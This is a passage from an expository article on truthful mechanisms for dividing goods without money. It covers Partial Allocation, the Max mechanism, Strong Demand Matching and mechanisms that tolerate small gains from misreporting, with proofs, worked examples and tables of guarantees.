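There are n − 1 of these ratios, so their average is at most n/(n − 1). By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, their product is at most (n/(n − 1))^(n−1). This product is 1/fᵢ, and therefore

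fᵢ ≥ (1 + 1/(n − 1))^−(n−1).

The guarantee is ½ for two players and 4/9 for three, and it falls towards 1/e as n grows. If the players have different weights, heavier players get a higher guarantee. For example, when Ann has twice Ben's weight, she keeps at least 58% of her PF value and he keeps at least 44% of his.

The limit is exact when everybody wants the same single good. With ten players, each one's presence reduces the others' shares from a ninth to a tenth, so each keeps 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of her tenth. The mechanism discards 61% of the good, although an equal split would have been truthful and wasted nothing.

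When players want different things, they can keep very different fractions. The computing cluster from earlier has a research team that needs processor time and memory equally, a database team that mostly needs memory, and a rendering team that needs only processor time.

| Team | PF value | Fraction kept | Final value | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.33 | 44% | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Database | 0.33 | 67% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
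| Rendering | 0.50 | 89% | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The other two teams would each gain 50% if the research team left, so the research team keeps the smallest fraction of its bundle possible with three players. The rendering team keeps most of its bundle because the research team would gain if it left, but the database team would lose.

Under dominant resource fairness, which is also truthful for Leontief valuations, the research team would get 0.44 instead of 0.15, and what the other two get would not change. Cole and colleagues argue that Partial Allocation could still improve on dominant resource fairness in other cases, and cite a 2012 study by Parkes and coauthors in which dominant resource fairness performed poorly on efficiency.

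They also prove that Partial Allocation leaves nobody envious if all valuations are linear or all are Leontief. The Leontief proof is short. Scale every PF value to 1, and let Dᵢ be the greatest product the others can have without player i. Player i then ends up with 1/Dᵢ and values player j's final bundle at vᵢ(x*ⱼ)/Dⱼ. To rule out envy, we need

Dⱼ ≥ vᵢ(x*ⱼ)·Dᵢ.

In the best division without i, j's bundle is some multiple c of j's PF bundle, because a Leontief player always wants goods in the same ratio. This bundle is worth c to j and c·vᵢ(x*ⱼ) to i. Giving it to i instead of j therefore produces a division without j whose product is Dᵢ·vᵢ(x*ⱼ). Dⱼ is the greatest product possible without j, so it is at least this large.

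### When it beats the equal split

For two players, Partial Allocation and the equal split have the same worst-case guarantee of 50%. Partial Allocation has the higher guarantee for three or more players, and for a hundred it guarantees 37%, compared with 1% for the equal split.

Either Partial Allocation or the equal split can be better, depending on the problem. A player always does better under Partial Allocation if her PF value is more than e ≈ 2.72 times her fair share of 1/n, because she keeps at least 1/e of her PF value. Two players both prefer Partial Allocation if the product of their PF values is more than ½, and both prefer the equal split if it is less. For example, if Ann valued A and B at 0.9 and 0.1 and Ben valued them at 0.1 and 0.9, each would have a PF value of 0.9 and would end up with 0.81 under Partial Allocation.

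Since the two players always agree on which mechanism is better, the divider can use that one. *Positive Results for Mechanism Design without Money* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2013) calls this the Max mechanism. It is truthful, even though choosing between two truthful mechanisms usually creates new reasons to lie. An honest player gets the larger of ½ and the product of the PF values. A lie can only switch her to the other mechanism or change what she gets from Partial Allocation, and neither can give her more.

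The Max mechanism guarantees both players their fair share as well as half of their PF value. It also achieves at least two thirds of the greatest total welfare. To see why, let S be the greatest total, and suppose that the values p and q achieve it. Neither is more than 1, so (1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 0, which means that

p·q ≥ p + q − 1 = S − 1.

The PF allocation maximizes the product of the players' values, so its product is also at least S − 1. Partial Allocation gives each player a value equal to this product, for a total of at least 2(S − 1), and the equal split always gives a total of at least 1. The larger of these two bounds is smallest relative to S when S = 1.5, so the better of the two mechanisms always achieves at least 1/1.5 = 2/3 of S.

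For linear valuations, this exceeded a known limit. Earlier researchers had proved that a mechanism can't guarantee more than half of the greatest total if one player, possibly chosen at random, picks a bundle from a fixed menu and the other gets the rest. The Max mechanism doesn't work this way. The best known upper limit for truthful mechanisms is 84%, which leaves room for improvement.

For Ann and Ben, the Max mechanism chooses the equal split, with a total of 1 out of a possible 1.30.

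### What the guarantee requires

Cole and colleagues state the 1/e guarantee for all homogeneous valuations, which is too broad. Their proof uses the proportional fairness condition, but the allocation that maximizes the product of valuations can violate this condition if valuations aren't concave.

The earlier example of three jobs and two machines, where maximizing the product of values gives the jobs 1, ½ and ½, is a counterexample. If the job with the whole machine left, each of the others would have a machine to itself, so that job keeps (½ × ½)/(1 × 1) = ¼ of its bundle. This is less than both 1/e and the 4/9 guaranteed for three players. Each of the other two keeps half of its bundle, so all three end up with a value of ¼, while an equal split of both machines would give them ⅓ each.

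Truthfulness doesn't depend on concavity, because its proof uses only homogeneity and the fact that the allocation maximizes the product of values. The guarantee also holds without concavity whenever a proportionally fair allocation exists. If the jobs care only about expected values, using lotteries restores the guarantee, and each job then keeps exactly 4/9.

A later proof of the same bound does assume concavity. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) study voters who divide a public budget among projects. They show that if every voter's utility is concave, adding one voter lowers the product of the others' utilities by at most a factor of e. They compare this with the earlier result for private goods, but don't discuss whether that result also needs concavity.

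They then use the bound to show that lying under the greatest-product rule can at most double a voter's utility. Their model covers the division of goods if each "project" is a complete assignment of the goods to players. Suppose player i lies, and compare the others' values after the lie with their values before it. After the lie, the others' product is at least 1/e of what it would be without her, and before the lie it was no higher than that. The product of their n − 1 ratios is therefore at least 1/e, so the sum of the ratios is at least

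(n − 1)·e^(−1/(n−1)) > n − 2.

Under the PF condition, the n ratios add up to at most n, so the liar's own ratio is less than 2. The proof doesn't use homogeneity, so maximizing the product of valuations limits the gain from lying even when the valuations are concave but not homogeneous. A market with equal budgets may not limit it in that case.

Partial Allocation itself needs some form of homogeneity, because the divider has to know how much value he destroys when he discards part of a bundle. If a player's valuation has degree d instead of one, he lets her keep a fraction fᵢ^(1/d) of her bundle, which leaves her with a fraction fᵢ of its value. For example, a player with the valuation √x who should keep half of her value keeps a quarter of her bundle.

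The goods also have to be uniform. Suppose Carol and Dave divide a strip of land two kilometres long. Dave likes all of it equally, but Carol wants only the stretch between 0.5 km and 1 km from the western end. If she is honest, her PF share is that half-kilometre. Her presence leaves Dave with 1.5 km instead of 2 km, so she keeps three quarters of her share, or 0.375 km. If she claims to like the whole first kilometre equally, her PF share is that kilometre and she keeps half of it. If the divider always discards the western part of a share, she gets the whole half-kilometre she wants.

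This example belongs to a family of examples from Bei and colleagues, who show that the most a player can gain from such lies is a factor between 1.44 and e. Discarding a randomly chosen part of each stretch solves the problem, as long as players care only about their average result.

Computing the outcome takes n + 1 PF allocations, one with all the players and one without each player. In large markets, the divider may have to approximate these. If each computed product is at least a fraction 1 − ε of the maximum, a player can gain at most a factor of (1 − ε)⁻² by lying. For an error of 0.1%, the gain is at most about 0.2%.

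### Strong Demand Matching

Partial Allocation wastes the most when many players want the same goods. For such cases, Cole and colleagues designed a second mechanism, Strong Demand Matching, which gives each player a share of only one good. It assumes linear valuations and works as follows.

1. Every player gets 1 token, and every good starts at a price of 1.
2. Each player looks for the goods that give her the most value per token. A good with price p has room for p players, rounded down, because each of them will receive 1/p of it.
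3. The divider places as many players as possible, each at one of her best goods.
4. If some players are left over, he raises the prices of the goods they want. He also raises the price of any good that the players already placed there like equally well, and so on along the chain. All these prices rise by the same factor until one of them reaches a whole number, which makes room for another player, or until somebody starts to like a new good equally well. He then tries again to place everyone.
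5. Once everybody has a place, each player receives 1/p of her good.

At the starting prices, Ann and Ben both want good A, but there is only enough for one of them. Its price rises to 1.5, where Ben gets 0.4 of value per token from either good (0.6/1.5 from A and 0.4/1 from B). Ben moves to B and gets all of it, for a value of 0.4. Ann gets two thirds of A, for a value of 0.6. Each has 80% of their PF value, and the divider discards a third of A.

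If Ben exaggerates his interest in A by reporting 0.7 and 0.3, the price of A rises to 2 before he is willing to switch. A can then be split between both players, and Ben gets half of it, which is worth only 0.3 to him.

A player cannot gain by lying because the mechanism always stops at the lowest prices, starting from 1, at which everyone can have one of their best goods. Suppose she lies and receives a good that really is one of her best at the resulting prices. Everyone could also have been placed at those prices if she had been honest, so the honest prices are no higher and she would have done at least as well. If the good is not one of her best, suppose she corrects her report at that point and the mechanism continues. It places her before the price of that good rises, so she gets something at least as valuable. The honest prices are no higher than the prices at which this continuation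 stops, so she would again have done at least as well by being honest.

### A guarantee that improves with demand

If p*ⱼ is the price of good j in the PF allocation, Strong Demand Matching guarantees every player at least

minⱼ p*ⱼ/⌈p*ⱼ⌉

of her PF value, where ⌈p*ⱼ⌉ is the price rounded up. For Ann and Ben the guarantee is the smaller of 1.2/2 and 0.8/1, or 60%, though they actually get 80%. If every good costs at least k tokens, the guarantee is at least k/(k + 1).

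The proof turns the PF allocation into one where each player holds a single good. A line connects each player to every good she buys. If the lines form a loop, the players in it can trade until one line disappears, without changing anybody's value. Repeating this leaves a collection of trees, each rooted at a player. Every player is then assigned to one of the goods just below her, or to the good above her if there are none below. A player assigned to the good above her spends her whole token on it. The only other player who can be assigned to a good is the one directly above it, so at most ⌈p*ⱼ⌉ players end up at good j.

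Multiplying all the PF prices by the largest value of ⌈p*ⱼ⌉/p*ⱼ leaves each player's best goods the same and gives every good room for the players assigned to it. The mechanism stops at the lowest prices that work, so its prices are no higher than these, which limits how much value any player can lose.

This doesn't contradict the general limit for truthful mechanisms, which is ¾ for two players and close to ½ for many. The proof of that limit uses far more goods than players, so most goods cost a tiny fraction of a token. PF prices add up to at most n, so they can all be at least k only if there are at least k players per good.

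Czechoslovakia's voucher privatization, in which citizens bid for shares in state firms, was the motivating example. If we count a citizen's 1,000 vouchers as one token, a firm that attracts as many vouchers as a thousand people hold costs 1,000 tokens. Its buyers then lose at most 0.1% to rounding. They would also have had no reason to bid strategically, which matters if the government wants to use the prices to learn what the firms are worth.

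But the mechanism would have given each citizen shares in a single firm. This makes no difference with linear valuations, though real investors usually want to spread their risk. A few unpopular firms would also weaken the guarantee for everyone, because it depends on the lowest ratio. If one firm's PF price were 0.2 tokens, the guarantee would be only 20%.

Logarithms also connect this mechanism to one with money. Choosing the good with the highest value per token is the same as choosing the one with the largest difference between log value and log price. Similarly, in a standard matching model, each buyer buys one item and wants the one with the largest difference between value and price. Strong Demand Matching raises prices by a common factor, which corresponds to raising them by a common amount in that model.

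### Two goods

With two goods, a truthful mechanism can come close to the PF values for any number of players. Cole and colleagues rank the players by how much they value the first good relative to the second. There is always a PF allocation where the players at the top get only the first good, those at the bottom get only the second, and at most one player in between gets some of both.

Their mechanism makes the player in between choose between sharing the first good equally with the players above her and sharing the second good equally with those below her, and she gets whichever is worth more to her. The divider then reduces everybody else's bundle so that all players get the same fraction of their PF values.

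This fraction is always at least n/(n + 1). Suppose the player in between is k-th in the list and values the first good at v and the second at 1. She can have 1/k of the first good or 1/(n − k + 1) of the second. Her PF value is (v + 1)/n, because both goods give her the same value per token and the two together cost n tokens. Her position is worst when both options are equally good, so that v = k/(n − k + 1). She then gets

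[1/(n − k + 1)] / [(v + 1)/n] = n/(n + 1)

of her PF value. For ten players, this is 91%.

The formula gives ⅔ for two players, but another mechanism does better. Ben values A at v = 1.5 times as much as B. The mechanism gives him 1/v of good B and ½ − 1/(2v²) of good A, and Ann gets the rest of A. Claiming a higher v would bring Ben more of A but less of B. If he reports r instead of v, his value, measured in units of good B, is

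v·(½ − 1/(2r²)) + 1/r.

Its slope is (v − r)/r³, which is positive when r is below v and negative when r is above it, so he does best by reporting r = v. The mechanism guarantees each player at least 2(√2 − 1) ≈ 83% of his PF value. Cole and colleagues also have a version for three players that guarantees about 78%.

The table compares the results for Ann and Ben when both are honest.

| Mechanism | Ann | Ben | Smaller share of PF value |
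|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness (not truthful) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Equal split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Partial Allocation | 0.375 | 0.375 | 50% |
| Strong Demand Matching | 0.60 | 0.40 | 80% |
| Two players, two goods | 0.65 | 0.43 | 87% |

Among the truthful mechanisms in the table, only the equal split gives Ben his fair share of 0.5.

### Allowing small gains from lying

A designer who tolerates some lying can discard less. In work published in final form in 2025, Bei and colleagues let player i keep a fraction fᵢ^c of her bundle, where c is between 0 and 1. Setting c = 0 gives plain proportional fairness, and c = 1 gives Partial Allocation. In between, every player gets at least e^(−c) of her PF value, and no player can multiply her value by more than 2^(1−c) by lying.

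The proof combines two earlier results. Apart from a factor that she can't influence, player i's final value is

[vᵢ(x)·Πₖ≠ᵢ vₖ(x)]^c · vᵢ(x)^(1−c),

where x is the allocation that the divider computes from the reports. Honesty makes the bracket as large as possible. A lie can at most double vᵢ(x), so it raises the last factor by at most 2^(1−c).

With c = ½, for example, Ann would keep 71% of her bundle and Ben 87% of his, giving them values of 0.53 and 0.43. Ben's false report of 0.88 and 0.12 would gain him about 9%, compared with 32% under plain proportional fairness. This mechanism guarantees at least 61% of the PF values and limits the gain from any lie to 41%. Bei and colleagues show that no deterministic mechanism with the same limit on gains can guarantee more than 2^(−c) of the PF values, which is 71% at c = ½.

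### The remaining gap

At c = 1, these bounds are 1/e and ½, the same as those Cole and colleagues published in 2012. For a given number of players, the best possible guarantee lies between the values in the last two columns of this table.

| Players | Partial Allocation guarantees | Upper limit for truthful mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 38.7% | 55% |
| 100 | 37.0% | 50.5% |

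As of December 2026, no published proof seems to have narrowed the gap. It is widest for two players, where the equal split still achieves the best known guarantee.

A mechanism might achieve a better guarantee if it aimed for a large product of values instead of protecting every player. Partial Allocation guarantees at least 1/e of the greatest geometric mean, since every player keeps at least that fraction of their proportionally fair value. The proof of the upper limit concerns the worst-off player, and Cole and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out a much better guarantee for the product. They left open whether a truthful mechanism could achieve one by giving some players less so that others get more.
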